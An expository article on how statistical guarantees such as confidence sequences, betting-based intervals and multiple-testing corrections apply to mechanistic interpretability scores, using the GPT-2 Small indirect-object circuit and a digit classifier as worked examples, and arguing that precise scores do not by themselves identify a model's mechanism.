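# Statistical guarantees for interpretability metrics and what they show about a model's mechanism

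## Interpretability claims and the scores used to test them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its millions or billions of internal numbers, and nobody writes down the procedure those numbers carry out. Researchers try to recover that procedure by proposing that certain parts of the network do certain jobs, then running experiments to test this. They report the outcome as a score, such as how much of a behaviour survives when they switch off everything outside the proposed parts.

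Since 2024, several groups have attached guarantees to such scores, including confidence intervals, hypothesis tests and mathematical proofs. These guarantees apply to the score itself, but researchers mostly want to use the score to establish mechanistic truth, meaning that an explanation describes the computation the network actually performs. They can know a score very precisely without knowing whether the explanation is true in this sense, because of how the experiments work.

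### A network as a graph

Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. Attention heads move information from one position to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at each position on its own. Neither overwrites what was there before. Each component takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. Leaving out a normalisation step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector after layer $\ell$ as

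$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell .$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts it into logits, one number for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means the network assigns that token a higher probability of coming next.

Components add their outputs to a shared sum, so the output of an early head can reach any later component. The network can therefore be drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another's input. The values that pass through the graph on a particular input are its activations. A circuit is a subset of the nodes and edges that is claimed to carry out a particular behaviour.

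### The indirect object task

One of the most studied circuits is in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct next word is "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence. Each prompt is scored by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 generated prompts, the mean difference was 3.56, and the correct name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. On a prompt with a difference of 3.56, the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". Other ways of counting success give lower figures. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger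 and colleagues (2025) had the model generate the answer outright and recorded 92%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%.

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model follows a three-step algorithm: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They matched these steps to heads. Duplicate-token heads, active at the second "John", signal that this name has occurred before and where. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the weight that later heads put on "John". Name-mover heads copy the name with the most weight, "Mary", into the output. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Some of them make the correct answer less likely, and eight "backup" name movers copy the name only when researchers disable the regular ones.

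### Ablation and patching

An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's activations during a run. The crudest kind is ablation, in which the researcher replaces a component's output with something uninformative and checks what goes wrong. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy, perhaps because later components depend on a typical, non-zero value. They used mean ablation instead, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that follow the same template but contain three unrelated names. The average keeps what those sentences share, such as their grammar, but loses the information that one name occurs twice in the original sentence.

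Activation patching is more targeted, since the replacement value comes from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which for IOI could go like this:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and save the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt in which Mary does the giving, so that the right answer becomes "John".
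3. Repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved in step 1.
4. Measure how far the logit difference moves back towards its clean value.

This direction, called denoising, tests whether the restored activations are sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Noising instead copies corrupted values into the clean run to test whether the original values were necessary.

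Restoring a component and damaging it can lead to different conclusions about its importance. Suppose a component C responds only when A and B both supply the right signal. Restoring A alone then does not recover the behaviour, but damaging A alone breaks it. If C needs only one of the two signals, restoring A alone recovers the behaviour and damaging A alone has no visible effect. GPT-2 Small contains something close to this second arrangement. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads supplied the name. Someone who saw only that result would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

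### Three scores

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit's output matches the full network's when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Definitions vary from paper to paper. Mueller and colleagues use a normalised version,

$$f = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is a behaviour score such as the average logit difference, $N$ is the full network, $C$ the circuit, and $\varnothing$ the network with every component ablated. If the full network scores 3.5, the fully ablated one 0.5 and the circuit 2.9, then $f = 2.4/3.0 = 0.8$. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 that it matches the full network on this score.

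Wang and colleagues instead used the plain gap between network and circuit. For their 26 heads it was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the behaviour. The circuit leaves out less of the model than the head count suggests, because they ablated only attention heads and left every MLP running. With all MLPs after the first layer knocked out, the model cannot do the task. They also scored a "naive" circuit, which omits the backup heads and the heads that push against the answer, and its gap was only 0.1. By faithfulness alone, the naive circuit is the better explanation, even though it omits heads the researchers knew were involved.

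Normalised patching recovery measures how much of the clean behaviour a patch restores. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, defines it as

$$\Delta = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{g_{\text{patch}}-g_{\text{corr}}}{g_{\text{clean}}-g_{\text{corr}}}\right),$$

where $g$ is the logit difference in the patched, corrupted and clean runs, and clipping turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. With a clean value of 3, a corrupted value of −3 and a patched value of 1.5, the recovery is 4.5/6 = 0.75.

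On IOI, Asiaee estimated an average recovery of 0.964 from restoring three name-mover heads. Recovery can be this high because the name movers sit late in the network, and their clean activations already contain what the earlier heads computed. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching a late component can restore a behaviour without any change to the earlier components that the behaviour depends on. The score is therefore good evidence that the three heads matter, but it is almost no evidence of how the network detects the repeated name.

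Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) differs from the other two in that an algorithm appears in its definition. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, illustrate it with a small task. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A simple algorithm for this has two intermediate variables, one for whether the first pair matches and one for whether the second does, and it compares them. To test whether a network works in the same way, a researcher needs an alignment map, which says which part of the network's internal state stands for which variable. Then come the swaps. Take the input triangle-triangle, triangle-square: the first pair matches, the second does not, and the answer is "false". Now replace the first variable with its value on another input, one that begins square-triangle. In the algorithm neither pair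 now matches, so the answer flips to "true". The researcher makes the corresponding swap inside the network and checks whether its answer flips as well. IIA is the share of such swaps on which the two agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(\text{network's output after the swap} = \text{algorithm's output after the matched swap})\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the outputs agree and 0 when they do not, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. Nine agreements in ten swaps give a score of 0.9. If the outputs agree on every swap and the variables also correspond, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

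In practice, researchers run a limited number of experiments and average the scores. They use this to estimate the average over a whole population of possible experiments, which is called the estimand. Researchers have to specify that population by choosing an input distribution (which prompts are used) and an intervention distribution (which components are swapped or ablated, how often, and where the replacement values come from). The meaning of the score depends on both choices. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or the corruption method can lead to different interpretability results on the same kind of experiment.

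### Four claims

Papers use such scores to support claims of quite different strength. In the case of IOI they would be:

1. The effect claim: a component affects the behaviour. Patching a certain name-mover head changes the logit difference.
2. The sufficiency claim: a circuit is enough to reproduce the behaviour. With all other heads ablated, the 26 heads still favour "Mary".
3. The algorithm claim: the network computes a given algorithm. It finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other.
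4. The uniqueness claim: no rival algorithm fits the network as well.

People who speak of a model's "true mechanism" usually mean the algorithm claim or the uniqueness claim, but most scores directly test the effect claim or the sufficiency claim. Patching recovery measures an effect, and faithfulness measures sufficiency under one kind of ablation. Neither formula includes an algorithm, so a circuit could get the same score even if its heads did something other than the three steps. IIA comes closer to testing the algorithm claim, but only relative to an alignment map that the researcher supplied or fitted.

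Uniqueness is a stronger claim and is hard to establish even with careful work. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, a kind of generalised arithmetic. One team published an account of the learned algorithm, a second argued that it was incomplete and offered another, and a third found both incomplete and proposed a broader account that includes them.

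Papers often seem to make stronger claims than their evidence supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that the wording of roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence. Typically, a paper reports an ablation result as the discovery of "the" circuit, when the experiment shows only that a circuit with this effect exists. They inferred the strength of a claim largely from its verbs ("encodes", "mediates"), and they concede that some of these verbs may only reflect the field's habits. The figure is therefore best read as a count of ambiguously worded claims, some of which will be errors.

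### Estimation and identification

Adding prompts helps with estimation by making the measured score more precise, but it doesn't help with identification, which is whether the score would answer the question even if we knew its exact value. Identification depends on which possible answers the experiment could distinguish.

Asiaee presents a method for computing confidence intervals for scores of this kind, but writes that it "does not guarantee that the chosen metric captures the desired notion of mechanistic ...". The method addresses estimation and leaves open whether the explanation being tested captures the causal structure of interest.

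A toy case from Wang and colleagues shows that a precisely estimated score can still fail to identify a model's mechanism. In this case, a model has two identical circuits that run in parallel, and either one is enough to produce the answer. A researcher finds one of them and ablates everything else. The output does not change on any prompt, so faithfulness is exactly 1, and testing more prompts can make the confidence interval around it as narrow as the researcher wants. The researcher can correctly claim that the circuit is sufficient, but would be wrong to claim that it is how the model does the task. The model uses both circuits, and testing a million more prompts this way would not reveal that.

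Researchers can detect a second copy of the mechanism outside the circuit by knocking out the same components in the circuit and in the full model, then comparing the two again. If they remove the whole discovered circuit, the full model can still do the task using the second copy, but the circuit has no components left to do it with. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it and the model behave similarly whichever part of the circuit is removed from both. Their IOI circuit did well when they removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads, they found some that produced a gap of up to 3.09 between circuit and model, 87% of the original logit difference.

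Lin and Liu (2026) make the general point in *Position* that "validation is not identification." They found no section in ten hand-picked papers stating the assumptions under which the experiments would identify a mechanism. Five of the ten treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separating it from those assumptions. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no such section, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would be unlikely to appear. Including the IOI paper among the five seems a little harsh. It never lists its assumptions, but it does say that faithfulness alone is not enough, and it reports the test that its own circuit failed.

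## Confidence intervals for a fidelity or patching score

Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF), treats scores such as IIA and patching recovery as sample averages, like the results of an opinion poll, and reports each with an interval that contains the estimand with a stated probability. Asiaee presented the method at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026. Its statistical tools come from earlier work, much of it on online experiments. The new step is applying them to interpretability scores, which researchers usually report without a margin of error.

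### Declaring the estimand

The researcher declares an input distribution $\mathcal{D}$, an intervention distribution $\Pi$ and a score $Y$ that always lies between 0 and 1. The estimand is then

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim \mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,],$$

with $X$ a random input and $I$ a random intervention. For IIA, $Y$ is 1 when the network and the explanation give different outputs after matched swaps, so $\theta$ is the rate of disagreement and fidelity is $F = 1-\theta$. For patching, $Y$ is the clipped recovery and $\theta$ is the average recovery itself.

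One of Asiaee's experiments shows how much detail the declaration needs. The network is a small classifier of handwritten digits from MNIST, with two hidden layers of 512 units and over 98% test accuracy. The explanation is a reduced network that keeps only some of the units in the second hidden layer. Each trial takes two images and, with probability $p$ for each kept unit, replaces the unit's activation on the first image with its activation on the second. The trial makes the same swaps in both networks and records whether they predict the same digit.

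The swap probability $p$ is part of $\Pi$. With 256 kept units, $p=0.1$ replaces about 26 of them on average and $p=0.5$ about 128. The two settings define different estimands, so a confidence interval for one has no coverage guarantee for the other. CIF also takes the correspondence between the reduced network and the full one as a given input.

The estimand is an average, so a high value doesn't rule out failures on individual prompts. If average recovery is 0.95, up to 10% of prompts could recover only half of the clean behaviour, provided the rest recover all of it. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that interventions support claims about an average effect over a set of prompts, but that claims about what a particular prompt would have produced under an intervention nobody ran are largely unverifiable.

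### A sample size fixed in advance

If the researcher chooses the number of trials $n$ before looking at any results, CIF can use Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result about averages of bounded quantities. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the sample average $\hat\theta_n$ satisfies

$$|\hat\theta_n-\theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

With 2,000 trials and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the half-width is $\sqrt{\log 40 / 4000} \approx \sqrt{3.69 / 4000} \approx 0.030$. Asiaee's estimate of 0.964 for restoring three name-mover heads on IOI would then have an interval from 0.934 to 0.994. A half-width of 0.01 would take about 18,400 trials, because the half-width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials.

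The formula uses only the range of the scores, so the interval must be wide enough for the worst case, where half the scores are 0 and half are 1. This makes it wider than necessary when the scores cluster together.

### Why repeated checking breaks the interval

Interpretability researchers rarely fix a sample size in advance. They run a few hundred interventions, look at the result and decide whether to continue. Suppose the true recovery is 0.89 and a researcher stops as soon as the confidence interval lies entirely above 0.90. The chance of getting such an interval is small at any single look, but each look adds another chance, and the researcher then stops collecting data that could correct the error.

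People who run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a website on live visitors, have the same habit. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) calls ordinary p-values and confidence intervals "wholly unreliable" when users make decisions while continuously monitoring a test. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which no attribute had any effect and tested for an effect after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Conventional tests with a nominal error rate of 5% produced false positives far more often than that, while tests designed for monitoring stayed below 5%. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) notes that a conventional test's false-positive rate rises to 100% if the number of looks is unlimited. Hoeffding intervals start out wider than necessary, which delays the problem but doesn't remove it, because a running average fluctuates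 enough to eventually leave any band that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The remedy is a confidence sequence. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ with

$$\mathbb{P}(\theta \in C_n \text{ for all } n \ge 1) \ge 1-\delta .$$

The coverage probability applies to all the intervals in the series at once, so the researcher may stop at any time and for any reason, including that the result looks good.

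CIF's simplest version divides the permitted error among the looks. The interval after $n$ trials gets the share

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2},$$

and these shares add up to $\delta$, because $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots = \pi^2/6$. The chance that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of the individual chances, so it is at most $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the first look may err with probability 0.03 and the 2,000th with probability 0.0000000076. Putting that last figure into Hoeffding's formula gives a half-width of 0.070 after 2,000 trials, more than twice the fixed-sample value. Getting back to 0.030 would take about 12,500 trials.

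Part of this extra width comes from the simple schedule. A boundary derived by Howard and colleagues, rescaled to scores between 0 and 1, gives about 0.046 at the same sample size. It also doesn't account for how much the scores actually vary.

### Betting against a candidate value

CIF's second construction does use the variation. It comes from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. For every possible value $m$ of the mean, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the true mean is not $m$. After $n$ scores $B_1,\dots,B_n$ the gambler's capital is

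$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda_t\,(B_t-m)\bigr),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet. It is positive for a bet that the mean is higher than $m$ and negative for a bet that it is lower, and the gambler must set it before seeing $B_t$. If the mean really is $m$, each factor has an expected value of 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality, from 1939, then limits how lucky the gambler can get:

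$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(K_n(m)\ge 1/\delta \text{ for some } n\bigr)\le\delta .$$

At 95% confidence, $1/\delta$ is 20, so the researcher rules out every $m$ against which the gambler has turned one unit into 20. The remaining values form the interval. Ville's inequality holds for all values of $n$ simultaneously, so the result is a confidence sequence.

We can test the claim that a reduced network agrees with the full one more than 90% of the time by scoring each agreement as 1 and each disagreement as 0, then betting against $m = 0.9$. CIF caps bets at ½, so an agreement multiplies the capital by at most $1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 1.05$. At that stake, one disagreement multiplies it by 0.55, which cancels the gains from about 12 agreements. Even with no disagreements, the capital takes 62 trials to pass 20. Asiaee reports almost the same minimum for a network with nothing removed, which took 64 trials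 to certify fidelity of 0.90 and 125 to certify 0.95. The Hoeffding sequence took 889 and 4,172 trials, respectively.

The betting method gives narrow intervals when scores vary little, because a gambler who bets against a slightly wrong value then wins a little in almost every round. On the IOI circuits, the half-width was about 0.005 after 2,000 prompts. The intervals for the three name movers compare as follows.

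| Method, 2,000 prompts, 95% confidence | Half-width | Interval around 0.964 | Valid under repeated checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, fixed sample size | 0.030 | 0.934 to 0.994 | no |
| Hoeffding sequence | 0.070 | 0.894 to 1 | yes |
| Betting sequence | 0.005 | 0.959 to 0.969 | yes |

The first two half-widths hold for any score between 0 and 1, while the third is specific to these data. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that the intervals from a close relative of the betting method widen as the standard deviation of the scores grows, and that they lose their advantage over a fixed-sample Hoeffding interval when half the scores are 0 and half are 1.

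Asiaee also checked by simulation that the intervals contain the true value as often as they should. The test used one reduced digit network, with 500 runs of up to 2,000 trials for each combination of confidence level and sampling method. In the harshest version, each run stopped the first time the interval, checked every 10 trials, excluded a value chosen in advance. Asiaee estimated the "true" value from a separate sample of 100,000 trials.

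| Nominal level | Betting, ordinary sampling | Betting, adaptive sampling | Betting, repeated checking | Hoeffding sequence, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| 0.95 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.966 | 1.000 |
| 0.90 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.930 | 1.000 |

Each coverage figure has to be compared with the nominal level in its own row. The lowest, 0.930, is for intervals with a nominal level of 0.90, so it is above the required level. At the 0.99 level, coverage was 0.992, and the 0.002 margin is smaller than the standard error of 0.004, but the proof does not depend on the simulation. The Hoeffding sequence always contained the true value in every setting, so its intervals were wider than necessary.

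### What clipping changes

These methods require scores between 0 and 1, but raw patching recovery can fall outside that range. A patch can push the logit difference past its clean value, or leave it further from that value than it was in the corrupted run. CIF therefore clips the recovery on each prompt before averaging, which changes the quantity being estimated.

Suppose a patch recovers 1.4 on one prompt and 0.6 on another. The raw average is 1.0, but clipping each value to between 0 and 1 gives an average of 0.8. If the values are instead −0.5 and 1, the raw average is 0.25 and the clipped average is 0.5. Clipping can therefore lower or raise the average. It also hides overshoot and treats a patch that damages the behaviour the same as one that does nothing. The confidence interval's guarantee applies only to the clipped average.

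Asiaee defends clipping because extreme values may come from putting the network into states it never normally reaches, and would then be poor evidence about its usual operation. Another reason to clip is that recovery is a ratio whose denominator can be close to zero. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports this problem with a normalised faithfulness score. In one task, the fully ablated model scored almost the same as the full model, and resampling the test prompts alone could shift the result by roughly 122 percentage points, compared with a median of 5.6 points across the tasks.

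Clipping stops such a prompt from dominating the average, but the prompt's score is still close to noise. If the clean logit difference is 0.1 and the corrupted one is 0, a patched value of 0.3 counts as full recovery and −0.3 as none. Clipping also never increases the variance of the scores, and betting intervals get narrower as variance falls, so the 0.005 half-width may be small partly because the scores are clipped. A confidence interval for the raw logit difference requires a method for unbounded quantities, which Howard and colleagues provide under extra assumptions about how extreme the values can be.

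### Sampling where failures are likely

A researcher who finds an intervention on which the explanation fails will want to try more like it. Failures then make up too much of the sample, so a plain average over the trials estimates the wrong quantity. CIF corrects for this with importance weights, multiplying each score by how often its intervention should have come up divided by how often it did.

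At step $t$ the researcher draws the intervention from a mixture

$$q_t = (1-\alpha)\,\Pi + \alpha\,\tilde q_t ,$$

where $\tilde q_t$ may favour whatever looked suspicious so far and $\alpha$ is its share. The weight is $w_t = \Pi(I_t)/q_t(I_t)$. Averaging $w_t Y_t$ over draws from $q_t$ cancels $q_t$ and leaves the average of $Y$ under $\Pi$, which is the original estimand.

Suppose there are two interventions, A and B, which $\Pi$ picks equally often. The explanation never fails on A and fails 20% of the time on B, so the true failure rate is 10%. A researcher who always favours B, with $\alpha = 0.6$, draws B 80% of the time and sees a failure rate of 16%. Weighting each B trial by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 recovers the true rate, since 16% times 0.625 is 10%.

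*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) used a similar idea earlier to give confidence sequences for one decision rule from data that another rule collected. The usual danger is that an intervention $\Pi$ picks often, but the sampler almost never picks, can get a very large weight. Capping the weights afterwards stabilizes the estimate, but *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) points out that it also breaks the argument for unbiasedness unless the analyst accounts for the bias. CIF avoids the problem by always leaving a share $1-\alpha$ of the draws to $\Pi$, so no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 0.3$ this limit is 1.43, and the Hoeffding sequence widens by that factor, from 0.070 to about 0.10 after 2,000 trials.

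Adaptive sampling helped little in the experiments. Asiaee compared ordinary sampling with two adaptive schemes, using betting intervals and five random seeds. One scheme was static and favoured units with large outgoing weights. The other shifted after every 100 trials towards units that had been involved in failures.

| Median trials needed | Ordinary | Static | Updated from failures |
|---|---|---|---|
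| To show that a poor reduction has fidelity below 0.70 | 88 | 201 | 118 |
| To certify that a borderline reduction has fidelity of at least 0.90 | 1,217 | 1,708 | 3,800 |

Asiaee concludes that learning from failures helps to find failures but hurts certification. The table clearly supports the claim about certification. The claim about finding failures holds against the static scheme, which the updated scheme outperformed on every seed. Compared with ordinary sampling, the updated scheme did better on three of five seeds but had a worse median. The test also measured how fast each scheme could reject a poor reduction, not how many distinct failures it found, so a scheme that is slow by this measure could still be useful to a researcher who wants examples to study.

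For good reductions, most of the slowdown comes from the arithmetic of betting. CIF divides each weighted score by the largest possible weight to keep it between 0 and 1, which also shrinks the target. At $\alpha=0.3$, the disagreement rate to be refuted falls from 10% to 7%, so an agreement multiplies the capital by at most 1.035 instead of 1.05. The minimum number of trials rises from 62 to 88, and to 202 at $\alpha=0.7$. Asiaee's medians for a reduction with fidelity of about 0.99 rose similarly, from 64 trials with ordinary sampling to 121 at $\alpha=0.3$ and 255 at $\alpha=0.7$.

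### Comparing two explanations and choosing among many

To compare two explanations, CIF runs both on the same inputs and interventions and estimates the average difference between their scores. Trials that are hard for one explanation tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation cancels. On the digit network with half of the units swapped, Asiaee compared two reductions that each kept 256 units. One kept a random selection, and the other replaced the removed units with linear functions of the kept ones. The second disagreed with the full network an estimated 3.3 percentage points less often. The Hoeffding half-width was 6.7 points, too wide to rule out zero difference, but the betting half-width was 1.6 points, narrow enough to rule it out.

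Choosing the best of many candidates also raises the chance of a false positive. If none of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads met some threshold and a researcher tested each at the 5% level, about seven could appear to meet it by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. For 144 heads, the gambler must then multiply the starting capital by 2,880 instead of 20, which takes about 2.7 times as many trials if the capital grows at a steady rate. The correction also increases the fixed-sample Hoeffding half-width at 2,000 trials from 0.030 to 0.047.

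Asiaee names a less strict alternative as the next step for CIF. The gambler's capital is an example of an e-value, which *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) defines as a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, give a procedure that sorts $K$ candidates from largest e-value to smallest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th e-value is at least $K/(k\delta)$, and accepts the top $k$. If 20 of the 144 heads pass at $\delta = 0.05$, each needs an e-value of only 144. The guarantee is weaker than Bonferroni's because it limits the expected share of false claims among the accepted ones to 5%, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of making even one false claim. The procedure works however the candidates depend on each other, which matters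 because researchers test heads of the same network on the same prompts.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, measured how often uncorrected selection leads to false reports. They tested sets of heads in GPT-2 Small and five models of the same architecture on IOI, replacing the heads' outputs with those from a prompt where the other name is repeated. A set succeeds on a prompt if the model then switches its answer. For each model they ran all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts, which gave the exact success rate of every subset on that population. They then imitated common practice by estimating all the rates from a small batch and reporting that a sufficient circuit of a given size exists if any estimate cleared the threshold. When the best set's true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this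 procedure made a false report 38% of the time with batches of 100 prompts and 16% of the time with batches of 2,000. A sequential certificate that accounts for the number of candidates made no such error in 3,600 attempts.

The old Bonferroni-style correction did well in this comparison. Confidence sequences that used it to divide the error needed 0.7 to 1.5 times as many interventions as He and colleagues' certificate. A claim that some circuit works needs only one success, so a more refined correction would gain little. False discovery control is more useful to a researcher who wants a long list of heads that matter.

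These corrections cover only the candidates the researcher counts. If someone tries 50 circuits, keeps one and computes an ordinary interval for it on the same prompts, the interval will be too optimistic. In a reporting checklist, Asiaee asks researchers either to correct for the search or to say plainly that they did not.

### The digit network: fidelity to what?

Asiaee built 12 reduced versions of the digit network, using four methods and keeping 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units. With $p = 0.5$, none came near the 0.90 threshold. With $p = 0.1$, several passed quickly. The results for three of the methods with 256 units kept were:

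| How the 256 units were chosen | Fidelity, 50% swapped | Fidelity, 10% swapped | Trials to certify 0.90 at 10%, betting | Same, Hoeffding sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the units whose activations vary least | 0.689 | 0.990 | 64 | 1,141 |
| Replace dropped units with linear functions of the rest | 0.559 | 0.984 | 93 | 1,219 |
| Drop units at random | 0.521 | 0.954 | 249 | 3,549 |

The fourth method set the dropped units to zero and scored about 0.10 throughout, which is what guessing gives with ten digits. Even when it kept 384 units, it scored no better, while random dropping with the same number kept scored 0.988 at the milder setting. The gap is so large that it probably reflects how this baseline worked more than the effect of zeroing units in general.

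In the row for random dropping, a random half of the layer gets a certificate of at least 0.90 after 249 trials, even though nobody would offer it as an account of how the network recognises digits. This is probably because 10% swaps change little. About 230 of the 256 kept units still hold their values from the first image, so both networks mostly go on predicting that image's digit, and the score is close to ordinary agreement on unmodified images. With half of the units swapped, the networks have to combine two images in the same way to agree, and agreement falls to 0.52. Both figures are correct for the $\Pi$ used to measure them.

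A further experiment varied both the score and $p$. At swap rates up to 20%, fidelity was between 0.94 and 0.99 whether Asiaee counted matching digits or measured the distance between the two networks' output probabilities, and the intervals overlapped. At 50% the intervals separated, with digit counting giving 0.674 and one of the distance measures, a clipped Kullback-Leibler divergence, giving 0.578. Asiaee recommends reporting results for both weak and strong interventions, which shows the dependence but leaves the reader to decide which setting is relevant to the mechanism. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that the choice of evaluation intervention can even reverse a ranking, giving the worse of two equally large circuits the higher faithfulness score.

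The method that certified fastest has a weakness that a confidence interval for its fidelity would not reveal. Asiaee (2026) demonstrates it in *Causal Mechanism Reduction* with networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a unit's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but makes the activation's variance 100 times larger, so a rule that drops low-variance units may keep one it would have dropped before. After random rescalings of this kind, the sets of units that the rule kept in functionally identical networks overlapped by 0.35 (shared units divided by all units in either set), close to the roughly 0.33 expected for two random halves of a layer. A rule that multiplies the variance by the squared size of the outgoing weights kept the same units every time, because the two changes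 cancel.

If rescaling a network makes the variance rule select an almost random set of units, that set might well pass too, since the random half of the digit network scored 0.954. Two nearly unrelated sets of units could then receive the same certificate for the same function. A reader who took each certificate as evidence about which units compute the function would reach two different conclusions.

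### IOI circuits of 3 and 13 heads

Asiaee tested five circuits of increasing size in GPT-2 Small. The candidates came from three automated search methods and the circuit that Wang and colleagues identified by hand. Each trial patched all of a circuit's heads at once, with a limit of 2,000 prompts.

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Prompts to certify 0.90, betting | Prompts to certify 0.95, betting |
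|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

With the Hoeffding sequence, no circuit reached 0.95 within the limit, and the two smallest did not reach 0.90. Betting saves considerable compute when every trial needs a full forward pass.

The number of prompts needed to certify that a circuit's average score is above a threshold depends mainly on the gap between the two. He and colleagues prove that the number of interventions needed grows with the inverse square of that gap. Asiaee's results fit this rule. The 3-head circuit is 0.014 above the threshold of 0.95 and the 13-head circuit is 0.022 above it, so the 3-head circuit should need about 2.5 times as many prompts, and it needed 2.4 times as many. Fast certification therefore shows only that a circuit's average is well above the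 threshold. Researchers can also use the rule to plan how many interventions they will need. He and colleagues registered 224 claims about circuits in seven language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, with a predicted range for the number of interventions each would take. They tested 223 and certified 220, using between 32 and 45,000 interventions per claim, and 89% of the counts fell within the predicted range.

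All five circuits are certified to have an average recovery of at least 0.95, at 95% confidence. At 2,000 prompts, the betting intervals for 3 and 13 heads overlap slightly, and the 7-head circuit scored below the 3-head one. A larger sample or a paired comparison could establish whether 0.964 and 0.972 really differ. But neither would help decide between an explanation with three heads and one with 13, because the three name movers score highly by passing on what earlier heads have computed.

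Requiring the smallest sufficient circuit does not solve this problem. He and colleagues tested each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small and every pair of them. No single head or pair switched the answer on more than 90% of their prompt pairs, but a set of three did, so three is the exact minimum for that population of prompts. But their intervention changes heads only at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The duplicate-token heads act earlier, at the second "John", so the experiment does not intervene on the step that detects the repeated name.

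## Hypothesis tests for circuits

A confidence interval gives a range for a circuit's average score, but readers also need a baseline to compare the score with, and zero is not always the right one. In *Query Circuits* (2025), randomly built circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on faithfulness for two multiple-choice benchmarks, so a circuit that scores 0.2 on them may be no better than a random one. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) made the first systematic attempt to supply such comparisons. It introduced five statistical tests and applied them to six circuits from earlier work.

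A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, which the researcher assumes is true and tries to reject. The researcher computes a statistic from the data and then a p-value, the probability of a statistic at least that extreme if the null were true. Shi and colleagues reject the null when the p-value is below 5%. Otherwise they retain it, which means only that the data did not contradict it.

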